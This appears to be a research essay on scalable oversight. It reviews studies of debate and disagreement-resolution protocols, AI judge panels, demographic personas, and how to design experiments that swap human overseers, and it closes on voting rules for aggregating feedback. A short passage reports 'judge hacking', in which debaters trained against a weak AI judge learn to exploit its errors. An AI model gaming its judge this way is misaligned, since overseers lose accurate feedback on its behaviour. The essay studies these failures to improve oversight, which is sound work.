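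Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 formed each panel and had to reach a consensus. Panels with a grounded majority were right 82% of the time. The average over both kinds of panel was 44%, so panels with an erroneous majority must have been right about 6% of the time. Changing one judge's belief therefore changed the panel's accuracy by about 76 percentage points. The effect is so large because the belief prompt determined nearly every answer, so the panel usually adopted the view most of its members started with.

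Accuracy also depended on the rule for reaching a verdict. It was 53.8% with a majority vote, 55.3% with a vote weighted by confidence and 44.0% when the judges had to agree. Panels with an erroneous majority already had low accuracy, so requiring agreement mainly hurt panels with a grounded majority, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9% during the discussion.

Discussion led some judges in the minority to conform. When the panel didn't have to agree, 25% of minority judges changed their answer, compared with 8% of majority judges. In three-judge panels of identical models, a minority judge who was right gave up the right answer 26% of the time, while one who was wrong adopted it only 18% of the time. This pattern reversed on panels of different models, clearly with seven judges but not reliably with three.

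Going from three judges to seven made no significant difference under any rule for combining their answers. Carro and colleagues conclude that the make-up of a panel and the rule it uses matter more than its size. They call these results preliminary because they tried only two sizes. Their mixed panels varied both the models and the demographic profiles, so either could explain why discussion helped those panels.

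### A protocol that leaves the judge little to decide

In debate, the judge chooses between two advisers who never switch sides. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the advisers switch. Two strong models that have given different answers look for the *crux*, the premise or step on which they disagree. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model reads the exchange and gives the verdict.

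The researchers tested this on 620 expert-level questions, such as graduate problems in physics and chemistry, on which exactly one of the two advisers started with the right answer. Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, each judged under both protocols, so the design is crossed. The table averages their accuracy over three sets of questions and two pairs of advisers.

| Judge | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
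|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.7% | 62.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 46.8% | 61.9% |

Swapping the judge changed average accuracy by 5 points under debate and by less than half a point under disagreement resolution. Which judge did better under debate depended on the questions and the advisers, so gains and losses partly cancelled out in that average. Within the six combinations of questions and advisers, the swap moved accuracy up or down by an average of 12.6 points under debate, but only 1.6 points under disagreement resolution.

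Jiang and colleagues derive a formula that explains this. Leaving out small error terms, it is

$$\text{accuracy} \approx P(\text{advisers agree on the right answer}) + P(\text{advisers still disagree}) \times q.$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the judge picks the right answer when the advisers still disagree. Under debate they always disagree, so replacing a judge that guesses ($q = 0.5$) with a perfect one ($q = 1$) would raise accuracy by 50 percentage points. Under disagreement resolution they disagreed at the end in at most 4% of cases, so the same replacement would add no more than 2 percentage points. When the advisers agreed, GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases.

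The verdict then depends more on the advisers than on the judge or the instructions. An average accuracy of about 62% means the advisers often agreed on the wrong answer, and the judge usually went along with it. Jiang and colleagues assume the advisers reason honestly, but honesty would not be enough on a question of values. If both advisers leaned towards telling patients everything, they might never disagree about the patient with the uncertain scan, and the judge would have no dispute to resolve.

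Which protocol worked better also seemed to depend on the judge's ability. Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a third judge and ranked the judges on each set of questions by their unaided scores. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but debate won by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the stronger ones. The researchers suggest that a capable judge can learn something from watching two advisers attack each other, while a weak judge finds it easier to check an agreed answer.

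This reversal is plausible but rests on little evidence, since it comes from only one pair of advisers. The judges' abilities hardly varied in the data for the other pair. The ranking can also depend on tiny differences. On one set of 126 questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 24.6% without help and Gemma-3-4B scored 26.2%, a difference of about two questions.

### AI copies of the human judges

When Claude Sonnet 4 judged alone, Carro and colleagues gave it at most a belief about the topic. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* went further and modelled AI judges on the people in its human study by giving GPT-4o a profile of each person, called a *persona*. Each persona listed the person's age, gender, education, type of neighbourhood, politics, and beliefs about vaccines, masks and the origin of COVID-19. The AI judges then assessed the same claims as the people, under the same protocols.

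After debate, the personas were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew their profiles and 77.3% when they didn't. The human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona 69.8%. The researchers see this as promising for the use of AI judges in oversight. The result is less encouraging if the personas are meant to imitate the human judges, because they were right about 8 points more often than the people they were copying.

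The researchers also measured how often the AI and human judges gave the same verdict.

| Protocol | Without a persona | With a persona |
|---|---:|---:|
| Consultancy | 52.2% | 64.7% |
| Debate | 67.9% | 66.1% |

Adding a persona made GPT-4o agree with the human judges noticeably more often under consultancy, but not under debate. The researchers compare these agreement rates with 50%, which is too low a baseline for judges who are usually right. Under debate, people were right 70.1% of the time and personas 78.5%, so they would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. They actually agreed 66.1% of the time, 5 points more. GPT-4o without a persona agreed with people 67.9% of the time, compared with 58% expected by the same calculation. So under debate, personas made GPT-4o more accurate but didn't make it share more of people's mistakes.

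For sceptical judges, agreement under debate was 70.4% without a persona and 64.8% with one. That drop could be chance, since it is based on about 216 sessions. Overall agreement is also a poor test of an overseer swap, because personas could match most human verdicts and still get the difference between sceptical and mainstream judges wrong.

### Does a persona stand in for a population?

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested whether giving an AI judge a demographic profile brings its ratings closer to those of the group named in the profile. They had 23 open-weight models rate, on five-point scales, how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite emails were and how intimate tweets were. For each text, they compared the model's probabilities for the five options with ratings from members of the group, taken from the collection that Orlikowski and colleagues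 had used.

Even without a profile, the models matched college-educated raters best, and most matched White raters better than Black or Asian ones. An experimenter who uses a model without a profile as a "typical" overseer is therefore favouring some people's judgments over others'.

Adding a profile brought *base models*, which have learned only to continue text, closer to the raters in every group. It did not reliably help *instruction-tuned* models, which are trained further to follow requests and are normally used as judges. Their average change was close to zero, but profiles brought them closer to White raters and men, and further from Black raters, Asian raters and women. Agreement fell most when they were asked for a Black woman's view of how offensive a comment was. Larger models gained no more from profiles than smaller ones.

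On politeness, only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the judge in the direction the group actually differed from the average rater. Most profiles still improved the match, because the models had rated emails as much less polite than people did and almost any profile raised their ratings.

An overseer swap compares one persona with another, so any shift that all personas share should cancel out. The swap effects shown here are differences between Occhipinti and colleagues' published averages for instruction-tuned models, in points on a five-point scale.

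| Swap | Ratings of | Real raters | Personas |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| White to Black | Offensiveness | +0.28 | +0.42 |
| | Politeness | +0.12 | −0.19 |
| | Intimacy | +0.17 | +0.19 |
| White to Asian | Offensiveness | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| | Politeness | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| | Intimacy | −0.12 | +0.07 |
| Men to women | Offensiveness | −0.01 | +0.17 |
| | Politeness | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| | Intimacy | +0.12 | +0.06 |

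The personas get the direction right in six of the nine swaps, and two of their estimates are very close. But the persona results don't show which estimates to trust. The personas exaggerate the real gap between Black and White raters on offensiveness by half and reverse it on politeness. They also create a gap between men and women on offensiveness, where the human raters barely differed. Occhipinti and colleagues attribute such errors to stereotypes, because the model seems to follow an expectation about the group instead of the group's actual judgments.

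#### Placebo personas

Any extra text in a prompt can change a model's answer, so a shift in ratings after demographics are added doesn't show that the model used them. Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) tested this with placebo personas in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* They told GPT-4o and Claude to answer as a person with a certain height, zodiac sign, house number and favourite colour, then compared the results with those from prompts that gave real raters' demographics.

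The demographic prompts changed GPT-4o's ratings by an average of 0.19 points for offensiveness and 0.25 for politeness. Some placebo prompts changed them more. Schäfer and colleagues still conclude that demographic prompts influence ratings more systematically, because they found no notable differences between placebo attributes.

Their measure makes it hard to say how large that influence is. It ignores the direction of each change, so random fluctuations add up instead of cancelling. If a model changed one rating in five by a single point when given the same prompt again, the measure would show a change of 0.20 points. Schäfer and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so they could not subtract this background variation. Both models also date from 2024, and newer ones may vary less. The placebo remains a useful control. If swapping a retired physician's persona for a recent patient's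 changes the disclosure rate by 10 points, and swapping house numbers changes it by 8, most of the apparent overseer effect may not come from the difference between a physician and a patient.

#### Training instead of prompting

An experimenter could instead train a model on text that members of the group have written. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using a small model, Phi-3 Mini. The trained versions were trained on Reddit forums where groups such as Germans or older people answer questions. The researchers put 193 questions from the World Values Survey to models representing ten groups and collected 500 answers to each question.

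On individual questions, the trained versions came closer than the personas to the real survey answers for eight of the ten groups. Williams and colleagues then checked whether the simulated groups' opinions were related to each other in the same way as people's. For instance, if human groups that care more about family also tend to respect authority more, the simulated groups should too. The pattern of these relationships correlated at 0.999 between two random halves of the human data, but at 0.16 between the personas and the human data, and at only 0.09 between the trained versions and the human data.

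Neither approach therefore produced a group with a realistic set of opinions. This matters for experiments on values because a persona that gives a plausible answer about telling patients the truth may express unrealistic views on religion or family, and those views could also affect its medical advice. A larger model might do better, and the Reddit users may differ from the people who answered the survey.

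The personas' answers also varied too little, and sometimes all 500 were the same. The trained versions' answers often varied more than real people's. When the personas in a panel agree with one another, the difference between two panels can look almost certain, even though we learn much less about a population from 500 answers by one persona than from the answers of 500 people.

#### A harder test

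Researchers could also test whether personas reproduce how differences between human raters change with the question asked. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) provides suitable data. The team recruited 637 people from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity to judge AI-generated images, partly to support work on steering AI judges towards particular groups. Each person rated how harmful they found an image and how harmful they thought others would find it.

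The gap between groups was wider when raters were asked about their own reaction than when they were asked about other people's. A Black rater had a 57% chance of giving a higher harm score than a White rater on the personal question and a 53% chance on the question about others. For women compared with men, the figures were 55% and 52%. Swap experiments are meant to detect small interactions like these between the rater and the question. Personas that gave plausible answers to the personal question but did not reproduce the narrower gap on the other would mislead an experimenter about the effect of changing the protocol.

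### What an experimenter can learn from AI judges

If a developer plans to use AI judges in the real system, swapping them measures the relevant overseer effect directly. The personas then don't need to resemble any human population, as long as the experiment uses the same models and prompts as the system. The difference between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro after debate would be a practical reason to test both before choosing one.

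AI judges can also reveal a weakness in a protocol before anyone recruits people. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that disagreement resolution may leave the judge with almost nothing to decide, because the advisers agree so often. Their agreement doesn't depend on who the judge is, so a human judge reading the same exchanges would see them agree just as often. Only an experiment with people can show whether they would accept the agreed answer as readily as GPT-4o-mini did.

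AI judges are less reliable for estimating how many people a human experiment needs. A simple two-by-two experiment with one judgment per person would need about 80 people per cell to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction as large as the 31 points found with Claude Sonnet 4. If the true interaction among people were 10 points, it would need about 750 per cell. Trying several models and placebo personas first would at least show how widely such estimates vary.

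But AI swaps can't establish the effect of replacing one human population with another. If a model recommends disclosure in 80% of cases when prompted to answer as a "recent patient" and 40% as a "retired physician", the gap might reflect how those groups actually judge, or only what the model learned to associate with the two descriptions. To find out, an experimenter would have to ask real patients and physicians to judge some of the same cases under each protocol.

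## How should a swap experiment on a decomposition protocol be designed?

The experiment needs two panels of people with different values, and each panel has to use both whole-case judging and decomposition. The main difficulties are keeping everything else the same across the four cells and recruiting enough people to detect an interaction.

### The basic experiment

Retired physicians and recent patients are an awkward pair for a real experiment because they differ in medical knowledge as well as in their views on disclosure. The experimenter can instead survey both groups and form two panels, each with the same mix of physicians and patients. The *disclosure panel* contains people who usually favour telling the patient now, and the *waiting panel* contains those who usually favour waiting until the finding is clearer.

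Screening people this way is affordable. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* ran a ten-minute survey of 650 people for just under $2,000, including fees. But people who give extreme answers once tend to give milder ones the next time. The experimenter should therefore survey the chosen members again with new questions and use the second result to measure the difference between the panels.

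Under both protocols, a team of four people from one panel judges each case. In whole-case judging, three members read the entire file and each recommend telling the patient now or waiting. The fourth sees only those recommendations and gives the verdict. In decomposition, three members each answer a different question, about the facts, who is affected or what the patient wants to know, and the fourth gives a verdict from their answers. Whole-case judging uses a team rather than one person so that the same number of people contribute under both protocols. This matters because pooling opinions can exaggerate a panel's leaning even when nobody splits the question.

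The experimenter assigns people to protocols and roles at random and draws every team's cases from one pool. All four cells should run in the same weeks, because running one protocol first would mix the protocol's effect with the effect of practice.

Before collecting any verdicts, the experimenter writes down the test questions, the scoring rules and the main comparison. The test could be 200 disclosure dilemmas that no team has judged, and the main comparison would be the interaction in the disclosure rate. Someone who picked the questions afterwards could probably find one set on which decomposition seemed to shrink the gap between the panels and another on which it seemed to widen it. The panels must also be free to push the score in either direction, which Ali and colleagues' raters were not.

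In the last step, the experimenter trains models on the teams' verdicts. For each case, the team's verdict determines which of two prepared answers is preferred. The experimenter uses DPO to train copies of one starting model on the preferences from each cell, then gives each copy the test. To see whether training preserves the gap between the panels' verdicts, the experimenter can compare that gap with the one between the trained models.

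### Which people does the swap replace?

In a decomposition protocol, one person writes the sub-questions, others answer them, and a combiner turns the answers into a verdict. The sub-questions may reflect their writer's values, so they are not necessarily neutral, even if an experimenter keeps them fixed and replaces only the answerers and combiners.

Suppose only members of the waiting panel write the questions. They ask how reliable the scan is, how much distress a false alarm would cause and how soon a second scan could settle the matter, but not what the patient wants. If the scan is unreliable and a second one is due next week, honest answers will lead both panels to recommend waiting. The swap will then show almost no overseer effect, even though the writers' values largely determined the verdict.

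The remedy is to have both panels write questions and answer both sets. These invented figures show the percentage of cases in which teams recommend disclosure.

| Who wrote the questions | Disclosure panel answers | Waiting panel answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Disclosure panel | 70 | 66 |
| Waiting panel | 50 | 46 |

An experimenter who had only the bottom row of the table would report that replacing the overseers changes the result by 4 points, and would miss that replacing the writers changes it by 20. In the basic experiment, half of the decomposition teams should therefore use questions from one panel's writers, and half should use questions from the other's. The writers should have no other role.

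More than one writer from each panel is needed, because otherwise the 20 points might reflect the ideas of two individuals. Six people from each panel could each write a set independently. If the sets from one panel differ from each other almost as much as they differ from the other panel's, the experimenter has learned more about individual writers than about the panels' values.

A larger experiment could also separate the answerers from the combiners. With two panels and three roles, there are eight combinations. The number of verdicts doesn't have to grow eightfold, because every verdict helps to estimate the average effect of each role. Detecting how the roles interact would take many more verdicts.

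### Separating values from beliefs, skill and effort

Two overseers with the same values can reach opposite verdicts if they believe different things about the case. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The viewers sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they thought it had grasped the ball. Someone who ignored this mistaken belief might conclude that the viewers wanted the hand to be in front of the ball.

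Lang and Forré model an evaluator's feedback as a sum over features. In simplified notation,

$$\text{score}(o) = \sum_k b_k(o)\, v_k.$$

Here $o$ is what the evaluator sees, $b_k(o)$ is how strongly the evaluator believes feature $k$ is present, and $v_k$ is how much the evaluator values that feature. A positive score could mean telling the patient, and a negative score could mean waiting.

Suppose everyone on both panels gives a value of +1 to telling a patient who wants to know and −1.5 to causing lasting distress. Both panels put the first feature at 0.9, but they disagree about the second. The disclosure panel puts lasting distress at 0.3, so its score for telling her is $0.9 - 0.45 = 0.45$, and it recommends telling her. The waiting panel puts it at 0.8, so its score is $0.9 - 1.2 = -0.3$, and it recommends waiting. Swapping these panels would change the verdict even though their values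 are the same.

To reduce this problem, the experimenter can put the disputed facts in the file, such as how many similar patients regretted hearing uncertain news. Overseers should also estimate the chance of lasting distress, but only after giving their verdicts, because estimating it first might lead those judging whole cases to break them into parts too. The experimenter can then compare members who made similar estimates and check whether the panels still disagree.

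The cases also need to vary. Lang and Forré show that, even when the beliefs are known, feedback fully identifies the values only if the cases differ enough. If every patient in the experiment wants to know and would suffer lasting distress, with both beliefs at 1, a score of −0.5 could come from values of +1 for wanting to know and −1.5 for distress, or from +0.5 and −1. Adding a calm patient who wants to know would distinguish the two evaluators, because the first would score her case 1 and the second 0.5. So the cases should include calm and anxious patients, some of whom want the news and some of whom don't. The theory assumes that researchers know which features a person cares about and can record exact scores. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has a full list of an evaluator's features, so in practice the theory is a guide to choosing cases rather than a way to determine values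 exactly.

Differences in effort are also hard to spot, because a careless person can look like someone with unusual values. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference labels usually have no true answer to check against, since annotators may legitimately disagree. The experimenter can add *competence items*, questions with right answers, such as whether the notes record a request for all results. If the panels score equally well on these, a difference in skill or effort is less likely to explain their verdicts. The experimenter should set the same exclusion rule for both panels in advance and also report the results without exclusions, since a quality filter can change whose values count.

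People may also change their answers if they know what the answers are for. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which annotators sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach a system the norms they wanted it to learn. Everyone in the experiment should therefore hear the same explanation of how a developer would use their verdicts.

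### Other reasons the score might change

Replacing one group of people with another changes the result a little, even if both come from the same panel. A *placebo swap* measures this change by replacing some disclosure teams with others. The effect of bringing in the waiting panel should clearly exceed it. The experimenter should run placebo swaps within both panels and under both protocols, because chance differences between groups may be larger in some combinations of panel and protocol than in others.

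#### The starting model

The model has leanings before any overseer trains it. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten reward models built on two families of language model, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. The reward models scored single-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", and those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom. One pair differed even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The researchers found similar differences in the underlying language models, and the differences persisted when they trained their own reward models on identical data.

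Every cell therefore needs the same starting model, which should take the test before training. Its score helps to interpret a null result, though subtracting it from all four cells' scores would not change the overseer effect. Suppose the untrained model recommends disclosure 70% of the time. If all four trained models also score 70%, the training may have been too weak to reveal any difference between panels. If all four score 50%, the training changed the model's recommendations, but neither swap made a difference. Repeating the experiment with a model from another family would show whether the effects depend on the starting model.

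#### The scorer

If another AI model scores the answers, it may misread one panel's style. A model trained by the waiting panel might write, "The scan showed something we need to look at again." One scorer could count that as telling the patient, and another as withholding the news. Scoring errors that raise every cell's disclosure rate equally don't affect the comparison, but misreading only one panel's style creates a false overseer effect.

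Test questions with fixed options avoid the problem, because nobody has to interpret the answer. For free text, the experimenter can use a second scorer. The researchers on the COVID-19 study counted an adviser's persuasion tactic only if both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash detected it. But two AI models can share a bias, so members of both panels should also score a sample of the answers without knowing which cell each one came from.

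#### Advisers that adapt to their judges

Under amplification or debate, a model learns from the verdicts it receives, so each panel will eventually face a model adapted to it. Carro and colleagues cite work in which debaters trained against a weaker AI judge learned to exploit its errors, which researchers call *judge hacking*. If an experimenter trains the model with one panel and then brings in the other, the second panel will face arguments designed to persuade the first.

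Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, offer a way to estimate what an adviser would learn. They argue that a judge's accuracy is a poor measure of a protocol. A judge who simply believed everything would do well with today's mostly truthful models, even though such a judge provides no oversight. They instead measure how much better an adviser does by arguing for the truth:

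$$\text{ASD} = \log p_{\top} - \log p_{\bot}.$$

Each term uses the probability the judge gives an answer after an adviser argues for it, with the true answer in the first term and the false answer in the second. If these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between the terms is about 0.29, so an adviser scores slightly higher by telling the truth.

The same calculation can compare telling the patient with waiting, a choice that has no answer key. Suppose the disclosure panel gives telling a probability of 0.8 after hearing the case for telling, and gives waiting 0.5 after hearing the case for waiting. The difference in natural log probability is +0.47, so an adviser would learn to argue for telling. If the waiting panel gives telling 0.5 and waiting 0.7, the difference is −0.34, and its adviser would learn to argue for waiting.

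Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues told their advisers which side to take rather than training them, so their measure shows what a protocol rewards, not what a model would learn from it. Measuring what a model learns requires training a separate adviser in each cell. Also testing both panels with one common adviser would show how much of the final gap comes from the panels' own verdicts and how much comes from the advisers adapting to them.

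### Paying people to judge by assigned values

People who favour disclosure may differ from people who favour waiting in ways that nobody measured, however carefully the experimenter matches the panels. Experimental economists avoid this problem by assigning values at random, an approach that Vernon Smith (1976), in *Experimental economics*, called *induced value theory*. In a typical market experiment, each buyer receives a private table showing how much the experimenter will pay for each unit of an otherwise worthless token. The table gives the buyer a reason to want tokens, and the experimenter knows how much each one is worth to that buyer.

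Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, explains that the method relies on people preferring more money to less. It also works when a shared outcome earns some participants money and costs others money, which is close to what a swap experiment needs.

In the doctor case, each file could include two ratings from 0 to 10: how much the patient wants to know, $t$, and how much a false alarm would hurt her, $h$. A random half of the teams would earn $2t - h$ cents more for a verdict to tell her than for a verdict to wait. The other half would earn $t - 2h$ cents more. For a patient with $t = 6$ and $h = 5$, teams in the first half would earn 7 cents more by telling her than by waiting, and teams in the second half would earn 4 cents less. Everyone on a team would have the same payment rule and earn money based on the team's verdict.

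Because the experimenter assigns the rules at random, the two groups should have similar skills, beliefs and habits. The experimenter also knows what each rule implies, which provides a benchmark that an experiment with real moral views lacks. Suppose perfect use of the rules would produce disclosure rates of 80% and 40%, a gap of 40 points. If the observed gap is 36 points under whole-case judging and 12 under decomposition, then whole-case judging preserves 90% of the assigned difference and decomposition preserves 30%.

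Smith also sets out the method's limits. People may dislike the effort of a task, care about its outcome for their own reasons, or compare their earnings with other people's. A participant who thinks it wrong to keep news from a patient may give up 4 cents rather than do it. Payments should therefore be private and large relative to the effort. Smith accepts that people can pretend the payments are real, but warns that the results then depend more on the particular experimenter, participants and task.

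A more basic problem is that a payment rule is explicit, whereas much of moral judgment may not be. Anyone who knows the formula can split it into questions about $t$ and $h$ without losing anything, but a doctor's sense that a patient isn't ready for the news is much harder to split. An experiment with assigned values could therefore overstate how well decomposition preserves real ones. If decomposition failed to preserve even the payment rules, though, it probably wouldn't preserve less explicit values either.

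Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested how changes to a protocol affect the preferences people report. They asked people to compare short journeys in a driving game with known rewards, such as −1 for each move and +50 for reaching the goal. They kept the rewards fixed and changed what people saw, how they were trained or which question they answered. People might prefer the journey that had earned more points so far, or the one that showed better decisions. Each kind of change significantly shifted preferences in at least some settings. Similarly, in the doctor case, people could give different verdicts if asked whether the advice turned out well or whether it was sensible given what the doctor knew. Both panels therefore need the same wording and training, and the result holds only for that wording.

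### How many verdicts does the experiment need?

A planner might reasonably hope to detect an interaction in the disclosure rate as large as the 10.5 points in the COVID-19 study, where overall accuracy was about 65%. With $n$ independent verdicts in each cell, a rate of $p$ has a variance of $p(1-p)/n$. The interaction combines four such rates, so its variance is four times as large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction $I$ at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment needs

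$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 4p(1-p)}{I^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 4 \times 0.65 \times 0.35}{0.105^2} \approx 650.$$

That is 650 verdicts per cell, or 2,600 in all. Detecting an average overseer effect of 10.5 points would take only about 650 in all, because the experimenter can pool the two protocols and compare two large groups instead of four smaller ones. An experiment just large enough to show that the panels differ by that much has about a quarter of the verdicts needed to show that decomposition changes the difference by the same number of points.

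Even if all 896 sessions in the COVID-19 study had been independent, the study would have had less than a 40% chance of detecting a true interaction of 10.5 points.

Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed only 200 people for their interaction test because they assumed a "medium" effect, $f = 0.25$. Here $f$ compares the spread of the interaction terms with the spread of individual outcomes. In a two-by-two experiment with rates around 65%, an $f$ of 0.25 would mean an interaction of about 48 points, while an interaction of 10.5 points would mean an $f$ of about 0.055. Their experiment had five protocols, so this conversion is only a rough guide, but it shows why planners should state the interaction they expect in points before translating it into a label like "medium".

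#### When teams judge more than one case

If each team of four gives only one verdict, 2,600 verdicts require 10,400 people. Letting teams judge several cases reduces the number of people, but verdicts from the same team tend to resemble one another and so carry less information. If each team judges $m$ cases, and the correlation between its verdicts is $\rho$, the experimenter should multiply the number of verdicts by

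$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With ten cases per team and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9. The experiment then needs 4,940 verdicts, but only 494 teams, or just under 2,000 people. A small pilot study could estimate the correlation. Carro and colleagues faced a similar problem when participants discussed a debate in the same room, so they adjusted their tests to treat the room rather than the person as the independent unit.

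### Following the same overseers under both protocols

The experiment can be smaller still if every team works under both protocols. Labour economists do something similar when they follow workers who change employers to separate the worker's contribution to pay from the employer's. A *movers design* for overseers compares each team's disclosure rate under decomposition with its own rate under whole-case judging. A team that is unusually keen on disclosure under both protocols no longer adds noise, because only the change counts. The interaction is the average change among waiting teams minus the average change among disclosure teams.

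Suppose each team judges ten cases under each protocol, with the same correlation as before, and the teams' true responses to the switch have a standard deviation of 8 points. The experiment would then need only about 135 teams, or 540 people. It would need more if the teams' responses varied more.

Movers can also help to interpret company records in which each panel has worked under only one condition. For example, patients might work only under decomposition, with a disclosure rate of 60%, while physicians judge only whole cases, with a rate of 40%. If some patients move to whole cases and their rate rises to 80%, the panels differ by 40 points on whole cases. But the records would still not show how physicians respond to decomposition, so estimating the interaction requires movers from both panels.

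How people are chosen to move can also affect the result. The judges who went on to debate in the COVID-19 study all moved in the same direction, and the researchers had selected them for thoughtful work. A company might likewise promote its most careful raters to whole cases. Their verdicts could then change because of practice or because they were already improving.

In a planned experiment, random halves of each panel should start with different protocols. This can't remove every effect of order. People who have answered separate questions about wishes, facts and distress may keep using them as a checklist when they later read a whole file, which would make the protocols look more alike than they are. People who start with whole cases have no such checklist, so the experimenter can test for this effect by comparing only the first protocol each team used. That comparison discards half the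 data and again needs the larger sample.

### Why each training run counts once

All these figures are for human verdicts. When the outcome is the behaviour of a trained model, asking the model more questions doesn't make up for training too few models. If the experimenter trains one model in each cell and collects 10,000 test answers from each, those answers measure the four models very precisely. But they don't show what would have happened with other members of the same panels or a different order of training data, so each cell provides only one observation for a claim about panels and protocols.

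The experimenter needs several training runs per cell, each using verdicts from a separate group of teams. Retraining on the same verdicts shows how much the training process varies, but not how much the people do.

Suppose models trained on different groups from one cell have disclosure rates with a standard deviation of 5 points. The earlier formula, with a variance of 25 in place of $p(1-p)$ and the interaction in points, gives

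$$\frac{7.84 \times 4 \times 25}{10.5^2} \approx 7.1.$$

The experiment needs eight runs per cell, or 32 in all, to allow for the extra uncertainty of such small samples. If each run needs 600 verdicts, the teams have to supply 19,200, more than seven times the 2,600 independent verdicts needed to compare the human judgments alone. The placebo swaps would need no extra runs, because any two runs from the same cell already compare different groups from one panel.

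In a second round of amplification, the trained models would answer some of the sub-questions. Each of the 32 models should help only the teams whose verdicts trained it. If all the teams shared one model, it would bring both panels' influence into every cell, and the gap between the panels could shrink even if decomposition did nothing to reduce it.

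## What can an attribution tell the designer of an oversight system?

A designer usually wants to know how the system would behave after a particular change, such as hiring different raters. A percentage share is little help because it depends on which panels and protocols were compared. The scores used to calculate it are more useful. If someone has already tested the same change with similar people, questions and starting models, the measured effect is a reasonable forecast.

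### Recruiting a wider pool of raters

Suppose the company behind the medical adviser has only hired retired physicians, and now wants to add recent patients until they make up a quarter of the pool. It should compare its current pool with the mixture it plans to hire, under the protocol it plans to keep. Comparing an all-physician panel with an all-patient panel would show how far the groups differ, but a panel that is one-quarter patients can have much less than a quarter of that effect.

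Majority voting can easily give a minority of raters less influence than their share of the pool. In a case where every physician would wait and every patient would tell, patients will be in the majority about 16% of the time if the company draws three raters at random from the mixed pool, and only about 5% of the time if it draws nine. If the company had trained on every rating instead, patients would have supplied about a quarter of the labels, however many raters judged each case.

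If the mixture raises the disclosure rate from 48% to 55%, and swapping one group of physicians for another changes it by only a point or two, the company can expect a similar rise when it hires from the same sources. It can't conclude that the public wants a rate of 55%, because people who sign up for paid rating work may differ from everyone else. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, note that developers have recruited evaluators through services like Mechanical Turk and Upwork. They suggest learning from the methods used to select citizens' assemblies, or letting the people a system affects vote for representatives.

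### Replacing majority vote

A developer that has kept the individual ratings can easily test this change by combining them in two ways and training a model on each result. Both runs should start from the same model, as they do in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026), which studies 60 simulated raters in groups that prefer concise, detailed or technical answers. Ali and colleagues made the comparison with human ratings and found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity more than majority voting did.

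*Social choice theory*, the mathematical study of how groups combine individual preferences into collective decisions, shows how much a decision can depend on the rule used to reach it. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 people rank three options. In the version below, the options are to tell the patient now, wait for a second scan, or first ask her how much she wants to know.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
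|---:|---|---|---|
| 4 | Tell | Wait | Ask |
| 4 | Tell | Ask | Wait |
| 9 | Wait | Ask | Tell |
| 4 | Ask | Tell | Wait |
| 2 | Ask | Wait | Tell |

Three well-known rules pick three different winners from these rankings:

- The *Borda count* gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. Asking wins with 25 points, ahead of waiting with 24 and telling with 20.
- *Instant runoff* eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is asking. Four of its six supporters prefer telling to waiting, so telling wins by 12 votes to 11.
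- *Ranked pairs* compares the options two at a time. Telling beats waiting 12–11, waiting beats asking 13–10, and asking beats telling 15–8, which makes a circle. The rule drops the narrowest of these victories, so waiting wins.

The overseers and their opinions are the same throughout, so the whole difference is a protocol effect. Looking for a perfect rule won't help, because Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that if a rule always produces a consistent ranking of three or more options, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options only by how people rank those two, it must follow one person's preferences.

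Developers who use standard training methods apply a voting rule whether or not they mean to. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons ranks answers by their Borda scores, at least in the ideal case of unlimited data and no restriction on the scores. If the developer first replaces each set of labels with the majority's choice, the model instead ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win (the *Copeland rule*). In the example, every option wins one contest, so majority labels would score all three equally, while the pooled labels would put asking first.

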